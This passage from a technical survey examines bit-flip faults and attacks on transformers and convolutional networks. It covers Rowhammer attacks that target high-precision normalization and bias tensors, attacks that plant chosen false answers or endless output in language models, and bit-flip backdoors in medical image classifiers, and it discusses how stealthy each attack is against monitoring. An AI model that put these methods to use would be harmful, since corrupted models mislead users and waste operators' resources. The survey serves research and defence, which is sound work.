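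Nobody has yet reported running SBWS on a transformer, where its first pass alone could take tens of millions of measurements. SBFA uses only 100 trials per round because it first uses gradients to rule out nearly all the weights. If the "scaled SBWS" that Frman and colleagues mention means a similar shortlist followed by measurements, the amount of computation is no longer much of an obstacle.

These results are limited evidence about hardware Trojans, because in all of the experiments the researchers changed the weights in software, and the changes stayed in place for every token. A Trojan's circuit would have to intercept the right weights each time the chip fetched them from memory.

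## Which architecture withstands the same faults better?

Each attack in the previous section selected its own target weights, so the results depend on both how well it selected them and how robust the network is. Giving both architectures the same faults should separate these two factors. Tests from 2023 and 2024 favoured transformers, but a larger one from 2026 found almost no difference between the two best-matched networks. None held enough conditions constant to settle the question.

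### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

For a fair comparison, both networks should do the same task on the same test examples, with similar accuracy before the faults and a similar number of weights. They should also use the same number format, because the format limits how much one bit flip can change a weight. The faults should affect the same kind of data, because a corrupted weight stays wrong for every input, while an error in a single multiplication spoils only one result.

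The number of faults is harder to equalize. Researchers can give both networks the same number of flips or the same fault rate, the probability that any one stored bit flips. These tests are very different when the networks differ in size. The table assumes 8 bits per weight. DS-CNN is a tiny convolutional network that recognizes spoken commands.

| Network | Weights | Flips at a rate of 1 in 100 million | Rate that gives ten flips |
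|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 22,600 | 0.002 | 1 in 18,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2 | 1 in 20 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 7 | 1 in 70 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 256 | 1 in 2.6 billion |

At the same bit-flip rate, the language model receives 125 times as many flips as ResNet-50, and storing it in 16 bits per weight would double that. Comparing the models at the same rate makes sense for natural memory errors, because a larger model occupies more memory and so has more errors. For an attacker who can cause only a few flips, it makes more sense to compare them at the same number of flips.

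A fair comparison also needs the same definition of failure for both architectures, with an allowance for what guessing would score on each task. It needs more than one network of each kind, because even closely related networks can differ greatly. Four sign flips chosen by Galil and colleagues removed 99.7% of EfficientNet-B3's accuracy and 1.6% of EfficientNet-B4's.

Training also affects how well a model withstands faults. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion weights, many of them under simulated faults that zeroed random blocks of four matrix elements. Models trained without faults were fragile under later faults, and at high fault rates, more training data could make them perform worse. Models trained with faults kept almost all of their capacity as long as the later fault rate stayed below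 the one in training. All of these models were transformers of one design, so training alone produced the difference. McCourt and colleagues suspect a link to super weights, whose number reportedly grows during training. A test that compares a briefly trained image classifier with a heavily trained language model may therefore measure the effect of training as much as that of architecture.

### Errors in the arithmetic of image classifiers

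In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four vision transformers (ViT-B, Swin-T, DeepViT-S and CaiT-XXS-24) with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They quantized all six models to 8 bits and measured accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images. They injected soft errors, which are random bit flips from causes such as radiation, into the results of individual multiplications and additions.

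Every network tolerated low error rates and then lost accuracy steeply. ResNet-18's accuracy began to decline at an error rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per bit, and that of Swin-T and CaiT at about $9 \times 10^{-10}$. The accuracy of the two ResNets also fell to zero faster once the decline had begun.

The rate counts flips per bit of arithmetic, so at the same rate, a network that calculates more also receives more flips. Swin-T does roughly two and a half times as many multiplications per image as ResNet-18, so it withstood about seven times as many flips before its accuracy started to drop. But Swin-T also has more than twice as many weights and started with higher accuracy, so attention may not be the reason it withstood more. Xue and colleagues make the claim only for "enhanced" vision transformers, and it may not hold for the original design, ViT-B.

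They also tested which layers were most vulnerable by protecting one layer perfectly, leaving the faults in all the others, and recording how much accuracy recovered. If faults have cut accuracy to 60% and protecting one layer raises it to 66%, that layer has a vulnerability factor of 6 points. The factors varied less between layers in the vision transformers than in the ResNets.

Xue and colleagues suggest two reasons why the layers of a vision transformer look about equally vulnerable: attention draws on the whole image, and the layers do similar amounts of arithmetic. The second could be enough to explain the result. In their experiment, a layer that does twice the arithmetic receives twice as many flips, so layers that do similar amounts will tend to look equally vulnerable. The result would then reflect where the flips landed more than how well each layer tolerates one.

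Inside the transformer blocks, the feed-forward part was the most vulnerable and attention much less so. The feed-forward part does much of the arithmetic, while softmax keeps every attention share between 0 and 1, which limits the harm from a wrong comparison score.

These results don't transfer directly to stored weights. The two architectures reuse their weights to different degrees, so their ranking could change if the same number of bit flips occurred in the weights.

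### Object detectors and range clipping

Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues' *Global Clipper* (2024) injected faults into the weights and neuron outputs of four object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and label them. Two of the detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, use transformers, and the other two, YOLOv3 and SSD, are convolutional. All four used 32-bit numbers, and each fault flipped either one bit or ten. The experiments covered three image datasets and about 3.3 million inferences.

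Their main measure, the rate of faulty detections, was the share of images for which a fault changed the count of false or missed objects, or produced an infinite value or NaN. It covers only flips in the nine highest bits (the sign and the exponent), so it shows how the detectors respond to the most dangerous flips rather than to typical ones.

The transformers were generally more resilient, whether one bit or ten were flipped. However, faults were injected into the 48 linear layers of the attention blocks in the transformer detectors, and into convolutional layers in YOLOv3 and SSD. DINO-DETR also contains a complete ResNet-50, which processes the image before the attention blocks and received no faults. The test therefore compares attention layers with convolutional layers, not whole detectors. Leaving out the ResNet-50 may also favour the transformers, because an error introduced later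 in a detector passes through fewer layers.

Xue and colleagues found larger differences between layers in ResNets, but Sved and colleagues found no pattern across the convolutional layers and a stable pattern across the attention layers that depended on each layer's function. This disagreement may come from how the faults were distributed. Sved and colleagues tested every layer with the same number of faulty inferences, so layers with more arithmetic did not receive more faults.

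The main aim of the study was a defence called range clipping. Before deployment, the defender runs normal data through the network (here 20% of the training set) and records the smallest and largest value that each protected layer produces. In service, the network replaces everything outside those bounds with zero:

$$\text{clip}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < B_{\text{lower}} \text{ or } x > B_{\text{upper}} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is infinite or NaN} \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

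With bounds of −4 and 6, a value of 3 passes unchanged and a value of $10^{30}$ becomes 0. An older variant, Ranger, replaces $10^{30}$ with the nearest bound, 6.

Engineers had developed both methods for convolutional networks and applied them after the activation functions. This leaves a gap in transformers, where an error can arise in a linear layer inside the attention block and spread to other tokens. Clipping the softmax output harms the model's accuracy, so Sved and colleagues clipped the linear layers as well as the activation functions. In DINO-DETR, faulty detections fell to nearly zero for errors in neuron outputs and to less than about 3% for errors in weights. On one street-scene dataset, weight faults had lowered DINO-DETR's average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 86.9 to 81.6, and clipping restored it. Lite-DETR needed zeroing after the activation functions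 and Ranger's rule in the linear layers.

Clipping stops only values that are too large or too small. If the allowed range is −4 to 6 and a sign flip turns a 3 into a −3, the network still uses the wrong value because it is within the range.

### Newer tests point to the number format

Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at the chip maker AMD (2026) have since compared the architectures under more closely matched conditions. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* covers 16 models, five of which classified the same 5,000 ImageNet images in the same three number formats. In each test, the researchers flipped one bit position in every value of a chosen part of the network. They counted how many of the lowest bit positions they could flip, one at a time, before accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.

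| Network | Type | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Convolutional | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 14 | 8 | 27 |

ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 have the same count in every format, even though ViT-L/16 has twelve times as many weights. In FP16 and FP32, the two transformers differ more from each other than ViT-L/16 does from any of the convolutional networks. Mubarik and colleagues conclude that tolerance depends on the number format and not the attention mechanism.

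That conclusion is reasonable for small errors, but the count only marks where damage begins, so two networks with the same count could respond very differently to a flip above it. Most of the faults also struck intermediate results, not weights. The counts don't quite fit their description either. Mubarik and colleagues call the tolerated positions mantissa bits, but FP16 has only ten of those, so Swin-B's 14 would have to include four of the five exponent bits. Yet elsewhere they describe the damage at the first exponent bit as catastrophic.

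Their work also casts doubt on the idea that transformers are evenly vulnerable across layers. When they added slight random noise to one layer of Llama-3 8B at a time, perplexity rose 12.5-fold for the most tolerant layer and 174,520-fold for the most sensitive. Xue and colleagues found a more even pattern in vision transformers.

*On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) gives some support for the role of number format. It reports that two-bit memory faults in Latte, a transformer that generates video, reduced quality scores by 46.3% on average when they reached the top exponent bit, but by at most 3.4% when they were confined to lower bits. The size of the error seemed to matter more than where or when it occurred.

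### CoarseHammer and the high-precision tensors

All these studies used random faults. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of an attack on both architectures. The attack, CoarseHammer, requires knowledge of a network's architecture but not its weights, and it uses no gradients or data. It targets a few small tensors (arrays of parameters) that quantization leaves in a wide format, and it can use a flip of any bit in them.

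The tests covered six convolutional networks and four language models. In the table, "chance" is the score for always giving the most common answer in the test set.

| Model | Task | Weights | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Small pictures, ten classes | 77,700 | 78.0% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | The same | 11.2 million | 95.9% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | The same | 23.5 million | 96.1% | 11.2% |
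| DenseNet121 | The same | 7.2 million | 82.2% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | Is there a person in the picture? | 211,000 | 85.4% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 22,600 | 92.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU, four-choice questions | 3.2 billion | 62.2% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | The same | 2.6 billion | 56.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same | 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 25% |
| Phi-4-Mini | The same | 3.8 billion | 63.3% | 25% |

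In the convolutional networks, the vulnerable tensors are the biases. Multiplying 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adding up the products gives sums far too large for 8 bits, so the hardware collects them in a 32-bit integer. It adds the bias to that sum, and therefore the software stores the bias as a 32-bit integer with the same step size $s$. Flipping bit $k$ of the bias, counted from zero, changes the sum by

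$$|\Delta| = s \times 2^k$$

The worst single-bit flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps. If the activation it multiplies is at most 127 steps from zero, the sum changes by at most $128 \times 127 = 16{,}256$ steps of size $s$. Flipping bit 14 of the bias changes the sum by 16,384 of these steps, and flipping bit 30 changes it by more than a billion. So flipping any of the top 18 bits of a 32-bit bias changes the sum more than any single flip in a weight can.

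An error in a bias also affects every position of its channel on every input, whereas an error in a weight has no effect wherever the activation is zero. The network then limits each result to the 8-bit range, which caps the error but leaves the whole channel stuck at its highest or lowest value for every image.

Abumandour and colleagues measured how much a bit flip changes the logits, the raw scores from which a classifier picks its answer. The expected squared change was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a flip in a typical bias tensor than for one in a typical 8-bit tensor, so the scores moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far. In ResNet18, the median single flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in a quantized tensor didn't lower it at all.

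Many language models have few biases or none, but they keep their normalization weights in high precision. Published files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, store these weights in FP32 even when the surrounding weights are quantized. The normalization weights therefore keep the exponent bits that quantization removes elsewhere. Flipping one of these bits can turn the same coordinate of every token's vector into an enormous number or NaN just before the vector enters an attention or feed-forward module.

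Attention biases, which Qwen2.5 has, are vulnerable for much the same reason as biases in convolutional networks. The model adds them to the queries, keys or values of every token. In both architectures, faults do the most damage in parameters that have a wide number format and affect every input, and neither property is specific to attention or convolution.

### Success rates and flip limits

Abumandour and colleagues first flipped bits in software to measure the attack without the difficulties of real memory. They flipped randomly chosen bits in the high-precision tensors one after another and counted a run as successful once accuracy had fallen to chance. They did 1,000 runs for each convolutional network and 200 for each language model.

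| | Convolutional networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Flips allowed per run | 32 | 64 |
| Lowest success rate of any model | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Hardest model, by median flips | ResNet50 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Median flips in its successful runs | 14 | 24 |

The medians exclude failed runs, so a typical attack on these two models needs somewhat more flips than these medians. The 81.5% is based on only 200 runs, so it has a margin of error of about five points.

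For four of the smaller or easier networks, the median successful run took 2 to 4 bit flips, while the gradient search by Rakin and colleagues needed 6 to 19. Knowing which tensors to target reduced the number of flips more than searching carefully for individual bits.

Random flips across all the parameters did far less damage. Even after 64 flips, median accuracy had hardly changed in five of the six convolutional networks. The exception was DS-CNN, which random flips ruined in 33.4% of runs. It keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in 32-bit tensors, so about one in ten random flips lands in those tensors.

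In the language models, random flips reduced accuracy to chance in at most 12.5% of runs. The high-precision tensors are the easiest place to do damage, but they hold less than 0.04% of these models' parameter bits, so 64 random flips have only about a 2.5% chance of hitting one. Most of the collapses in the worst-affected model must therefore have come from flips in the 8-bit weights, or perhaps in the scale factors stored with them.

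Quantizing the weights further didn't help. CoarseHammer still succeeded in 96% of runs on Llama-3.2-3B in two formats with roughly 6 and 4 bits per weight, because both leave the normalization weights unchanged. On ResNet8 and ResNet18 with 6-bit and 4-bit weights, it succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs.

Continued training partly protected the larger networks. Abumandour and colleagues trained the convolutional networks for 50 more passes through the data and flipped up to four bits at the start of each pass. Four networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 did so in 92% of runs and ResNet50 in 44%, because training repaired some of the damage between flips. The team didn't repeat this test with the language models.

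Range clipping worked well on 32-bit object detectors but did not change the attack success rate on any of the six convolutional networks. Abumandour and colleagues clipped activations with Ranger, whose bounds matched the ends of the 8-bit range in 91% of the activation layers. In those layers, a damaged bias pushes its channel to the bound but not past it, so Ranger has nothing to clip. Stricter bounds for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

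### Results on a real machine

Abumandour and colleagues then used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on a desktop computer whose memory has a built-in countermeasure. The models ran on the CPU, not a GPU. They reported results for every model except DenseNet121, and the table shows the results from one attack configuration.

| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance | Average flips in the target tensors |
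|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 67.0 |

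All four language models ended at chance level, and so, roughly, did the convolutional networks except ResNet50. The language models received 64 to 67 bit flips on average and the convolutional networks only 3 to 12, so these results don't show that the language models are weaker. ResNet50 received about ten flips, fewer than the 14 that its median successful run needed in software, so its better result may only reflect a milder attack.

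The flips sometimes corrupted other data in memory. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on convolutional networks crashed the program, and none of those on language models did. The attack also requires the target tensors to be in ordinary memory. An accelerator that keeps them on the chip would be safe from Rowhammer but might still be vulnerable to a Trojan in that chip.

### Why the numbers don't give a ranking

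ResNet50 collapsed after 14 bit flips and Qwen2.5-1.5B after 24, but the transformer was less robust relative to its size. At 8 bits per weight, that is one flip for every 13 million parameter bits in ResNet50 and one for every 500 million in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the language model collapsed at a flip rate 37 times lower.

The success rates aren't comparable either, because attacks on the language models were allowed 64 flips, while attacks on the convolutional networks were allowed 32. Half of the successful runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B took 24 flips or more, and some of them would probably have failed under the lower limit.

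The tasks also differ in how far accuracy must fall to reach chance, which is 85 percentage points for ResNet50 and only 31.5 for Gemma-2-2B. A language model at chance on four-choice questions may be producing nonsense, or it may still write fluently and have lost only the ability to choose between the options, a distinction that doesn't apply to the classifiers.

The target tensors also differ in format, with 32-bit integers in the convolutional networks and floating-point numbers in the language models. Separating the effect of architecture from that of format would require attacking a vision transformer and a convolutional network of similar size and accuracy on the same images, both quantized with the same software. CoarseHammer would be easy to apply to such a pair, but Abumandour and colleagues tested no vision transformers.

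### Robust to random flips, fragile to chosen ones

A test with random faults measures what an average flip does, while an attacker needs only one of the worst. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 8 bits each, and 100 of its 64 billion bits would each ruin it if flipped. With $m$ critical bits among $B$ bits in total, the chance that $n$ random flips hit at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{B}\right)^n \approx \frac{nm}{B}$$

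A thousand random flips have about a one in 640,000 chance of hitting any of the 100 bits that can each cause a collapse. A tester could repeat the experiment for years without seeing one, while an attacker who knows the location of one of these bits needs only a single flip.

CoarseHammer lies between these extremes because the attacker knows the region but not the exact bit. In a language model whose high-precision tensors hold one in every 2,500 bits, a flip aimed at those tensors is 2,500 times as likely to hit them as a flip at a random location.

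Averages and medians can also hide collapses. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested the small language model OPT-125M with random faults and found that perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but 26 of 500 ended in severe damage. A single faulty bit could reproduce some of these collapses.

The formula also shows that a larger model can look more robust merely because of its size. With a fixed number of flips, adding harmless weights increases $B$ and lowers the chance of a collapse. At a fixed fault rate, however, $n$ grows in proportion to $B$, and the chance depends only on the number of critical bits. The extra weights make no difference to an attacker who already knows one of those bits.

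## What can altered weights do to a generative transformer?

A classifier runs once per input and returns a label from a fixed list. A generative transformer runs once for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it. If a damaged model picks an acceptable token 99% of the time, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no bad token is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 98% per token, it is about 2%. Real models recover from some bad tokens, and their errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration of how slight damage adds up.

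In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that errors compounded when they flipped bits anywhere in a language model. In many cases the output became NaN after a few flips, and in others it filled with garbled symbols. They think normalization and softmax magnify an early error, which then recurs with every new token.

Such a collapse is easy to notice, as when Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated one sentence over and over. A damaged classifier still returns a valid label, which looks no different when it is wrong, so a Trojan that gradually lowers the classifier's accuracy can go unnoticed. To go unnoticed in a generator, a Trojan has to make the content wrong while keeping the text fluent, relevant and of normal length. A user reading one answer notices different things from an operator who logs response lengths or a tester who asks questions with known answers, so a claim that an attack is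 stealthy means little unless the observer is specified.

### Fluent but wrong answers

An attacker can make a language model give wrong answers by raising its loss on the right ones. This usually garbles the text too, because perplexity is the exponential of that loss. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for bit flips that keep perplexity low but reduce the probability of content words in the model's normal answers, such as "Everest" in an answer about the tallest mountain.

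The attack targeted five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, flipping 50 bits in the 8-bit versions and 100 in the 4-bit versions. The table shows the 8-bit results. Accuracy was measured on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Naturalness before | Naturalness after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
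|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 7.6% | 66.0 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3% | 12.3% | 78.1 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 8.7% | 83.4 | 66.8 | 23.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% | 0.0% | 91.2 | 60.8 | 28.1 | 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 9.1% | 83.8 | 61.2 | 11.0 | 65.7 |

The paper's leading example is Llama-3.1-8B, where naturalness fell by only 3 points. In the other four models it fell by 17 to 30.

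The scores are also generous. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether an answer was correct, logical or coherent in context, and to mark as leniently as possible. In their instructions, the sentence "49 field goos to be the one that got the 21." earns 60 points. The damaged models scored between 60.5 and 66.8, so they still produced recognizable words in something like sentences.

Xu and colleagues argue that the wrong answers resemble ordinary hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make. In two of their 13 published examples, the damaged model's answers fit that description well, naming Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain and Thomas Jefferson as the first US president. In most of the others, the model didn't follow the prompt. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about booking a flight to Paris, it wrote that it was 73 years old and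 had always wanted to fly to France.

The attack can evade a filter that looks for gibberish, but a short routine test would detect it. A single wrong answer wouldn't reveal the attack, because Llama-3.1-8B got a quarter of trivia questions wrong even before it, but the error rate would. On ten of the arithmetic problems, the undamaged model would get six or seven right on average and the damaged one fewer than one. An operator who regularly ran a fixed text through the model would also see its perplexity rise to between two and six times its normal value.

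Keeping the text fluent also seems to take more flips. Accuracy in the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B dropped sharply after about 20 flips, whereas GenBFA reduced the accuracy of the closely related Llama-3-8B to 0% with three flips and left it producing gibberish. When Xu and colleagues removed the limit on perplexity, their attack also reduced accuracy to 0%, but naturalness fell to 8.5.

### False answers to chosen questions

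An attacker can get past general tests by leaving most of a model's answers unchanged. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), from the same team as *SBFA*, made three language models give chosen false answers when asked who was the first president of the United States and which mountain is the highest. This took between 3 and 14 bit flips, all in the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The search favoured flips that made the false answers more likely but did little harm to performance on unrelated text or questions.

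Guo and colleagues tested the model on arithmetic (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA) and reading comprehension (DROP) to show that the rest of it still worked. They don't give the scores before the attack, so the table compares their results with those of Xu and colleagues, who tested undamaged 8-bit versions of the same models.

| Model | Flips | Arithmetic, undamaged / attacked | Trivia, undamaged / attacked | Reading, undamaged / attacked |
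|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 65.7% / 65% | 74.8% / 36% | 49.3% / 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76.0% / 81% | 70.9% / 48% | 68.2% / 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 83.2% / 65% | 74.7% / 52% | 65.1% / 62% |

The two teams must have tested the models somewhat differently, since an attack is unlikely to improve reading comprehension by seven points, so we can't treat the differences in scores as the effect of the attack. Still, the trivia scores are 23 to 39 points lower in all three models, and trivia tests factual recall, the ability closest to the two attacked questions. If the attack caused even half of that gap, a standard benchmark would detect the damage. Testing the undamaged models under the same conditions would show how much of the gap the attack caused.

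Plausible falsehoods needed fewer flips than absurd ones. In Qwen3-8B, one flip made the model name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese first name unrelated to the question, took eight. Before the attack, the model's average loss per token was 7.5 for Harrison's name and 15.4 for "Sakiko", or probabilities of about one in 1,800 and one in 5 million. Flips also do less damage to the model's other abilities when they only have to raise the probability of an already plausible answer. With invented answers to both questions, the attack took 32 flips and accuracy on arithmetic was 60%, compared with 81% when both false answers were plausible.

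An attack doesn't always keep its errors to the chosen questions. When the search could use every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, four flips produced both false answers but also reduced accuracy to 0% on arithmetic and 6% on trivia. Guo and colleagues report no results for rewordings of the two questions, so each false answer might appear only for one exact phrasing. This would make the attack harder to detect but less useful.

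The hardware evidence is limited too. Guo and colleagues describe using Rowhammer to flip bits on an old desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. Qwen3-8B takes up about 16 GB in BF16, so that machine couldn't have held the whole model in memory. Guo and colleagues don't report separately how a model behaved after physical flips.

### Answers that don't stop

A language model ends its answer by producing an end token. If it never does, it keeps generating text until it reaches the operator's length limit. The user waits longer and may pay for every extra token, while the provider loses computing capacity.

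Yan and colleagues altered only the weights that produce the end token's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and for any two other tokens with scores $l_i$ and $l_j$,

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{\,l_i - l_j}$$

The end token's score doesn't appear in this ratio, so lowering it leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. Yan and colleagues conclude that this minimizes disruption to the text.

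The ratio only describes one step, however. Suppose an answer is complete and the end token has a probability of 90%, with two other tokens at 6% and 4%. If the attack pushes the end token's probability to nearly zero, the other two rise to about 60% and 40%. Their ratio is the same, but the model now has to extend a finished answer with a token it would rarely have chosen, and then generate more text from there.

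Yan and colleagues tested the attack on ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, using 100 everyday instructions. Flipping one to four bits made 90–100% of the answers run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. In Llama-3-8B, one flip raised the average answer length from 260 tokens to 2,048. Sampling with more randomness weakened the effect because the end token was then more likely to appear. At a temperature of 1.0, a common setting, 71% of Llama-3-8B's answers reached the limit.

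The evidence that the text stays normal is weak. Yan and colleagues measured grammar errors and reading ease on three models and found only small changes. Their reading-ease score depends on words per sentence and syllables per word, and repeating a paragraph a hundred times changes neither. In their published examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answered a question about the capital of France and then praised Paris in a loop, and Vicuna-7B wrote a numbered list of more than a hundred countries, many of them repeats. They didn't measure whether the models still answered correctly, although preserving accuracy was one of their aims.

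The attack made Llama-3-8B's average answer eight times as long, and every answer ran to the length limit. A user would notice this almost immediately, as would an operator who logs response lengths, so the attack isn't stealthy in practice. It still does harm until someone responds.

Some damaged models also generated new instructions and then responded to them. Yan and colleagues warn that this could leak system prompts, the confidential instructions an operator gives a model. But their published example contains a generic line telling the model to be a helpful assistant, which could just as well have come from its training data.

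### Endless output from mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router decides which experts process each token. In *Groundhog*, Lin and colleagues found that some experts are active far more often when the model is about to stop than during the rest of its answer. They flipped three bits per expert in the routers to keep tokens away from those experts. One version of the attack targets a few experts in a single layer, and the other targets more experts across the model.

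The table shows the results for sorting news articles into categories, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Flips | Average increase in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6 | 202% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 111 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6 | 526% | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18 | 38,400% | 81.0% | 38.0% |
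| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 | 15.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75 | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

The largest percentages overstate the effect, because with a limit of 1,024 tokens, an answer can grow by 46,400% only if it is normally a word or two long. They also come from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose accuracy collapsed, so they don't support the claim that the attack largely preserves what the model can do. Mixtral with 111 flips is a better example, since its answers became about 26 times as long while it lost only four points of accuracy. But accuracy can stay high even when most of an answer is a loop, because in the published examples the category comes at the start and the loop follows it.

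Repetition lowers perplexity because each token in a loop is easy to predict from the previous round. If a model repeats a sentence and gives every token a probability of 99%, the perplexity is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Lin and colleagues also treat low perplexity as a sign of meaningful text, but a monitor that only looked for high perplexity would miss repetition, the most obvious symptom of this attack.

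Lin and colleagues obtained the paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, by switching off the relevant experts in software rather than by flipping bits. They did the same to Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model that plans and carries out programming tasks as an agent. The altered model used about six times as many planning tokens, reached the step limit on all ten tasks, and in some cases filled its plans with nothing but consecutive numbers.

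They also used it to lengthen the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B write before answering. Many services hide this reasoning from users but charge for it, so users might not notice the extra length, though the operator would. In the worst case, the model reached its length limit and gave no answer.

Changing the end token's weights seems easier than attacking the routers as a way to make a mixture-of-experts model keep generating text. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of ten models Yan and colleagues tested, two flips to those weights made 98% of answers reach the length limit. The router attack used at least 18 flips on the same model and ruined its accuracy. The prompts and limits differed, but the end token depends on one small set of weights in both dense and mixture-of-experts models, which seems to make it easier to attack.

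### Triggered behaviour

A backdoor is the hardest kind of damage to find by testing, because the model should behave normally until the secret trigger appears. *TrojBits* (2023) is an early bit-flip backdoor attack on language models, and *FlipVLA* (2026) concerns models that control robots.

Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Hammering the Diagnosis*, tried to plant a backdoor in image classifiers for medical scans. They flipped 20 bits in the final layer of MobileViT, a small vision transformer, then placed a white square in the corner of each picture as the trigger. The table shows results for four models on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images. ResNet18, a convolutional network, is included for comparison.

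| Model | Accuracy before | After flips | After flips, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 91.7% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Swin-Tiny | 91.4% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| DeiT-S | 91.3% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| ResNet18 | 91.7% | 63.6% | 66.0% |

The flips were inconspicuous in only two of the four models. Swin-Tiny lost almost nothing and MobileViT lost about five points, a drop that a hospital might not notice. DeiT-S and ResNet18 failed so badly that any test would reveal the damage. DeiT-S, a transformer, fared worst, so the results don't suggest that such flips are harder to notice in transformers.

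It is also unclear whether the backdoor works. Saber Latibari and colleagues describe 82.5% as the share of marked images that MobileViT assigned to their chosen class, but they label the same figure accuracy in their results table. In all four models, the figure with the white square is within about six points of the accuracy without it, as we would expect if the square made little difference. They chose which weights to flip by position and likely influence, without reference to the square. In separate tests on other layers of MobileViT, they report success rates of 93–100% with little loss of accuracy. To interpret any of these rates, we would need to know how often the altered model picks the chosen class without the square, and how often the unaltered model picks it with the square.

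### Old effects and new ones

Most of these effects have a counterpart in convolutional classifiers. *TBT* planted a backdoor with bit flips, and Clements and Lao made a network misclassify one selected image. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier bit-flip attacks could make classifiers mislabel chosen inputs. Language models allow a wider range of errors, because the attacker can choose any text, including a false statement that a reader would believe, instead of a wrong label from a fixed list.

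Fluent but wrong answers from a language model are the counterpart of an ordinary loss of accuracy in a classifier. A classifier's output stays well formed because every possible output is a valid label, but an attacker needs extra bit flips to keep a language model fluent, and even then the published examples often read strangely.

Endless output is the newest of these effects. A standard image classifier does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, so altered weights can't make it run longer. Object detectors are a partial exception, because the number of candidate boxes they process varies between images. Yan and colleagues cite several attacks that slow detectors down, including one that uses a backdoor.

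## What would a hardware Trojan against a transformer need?

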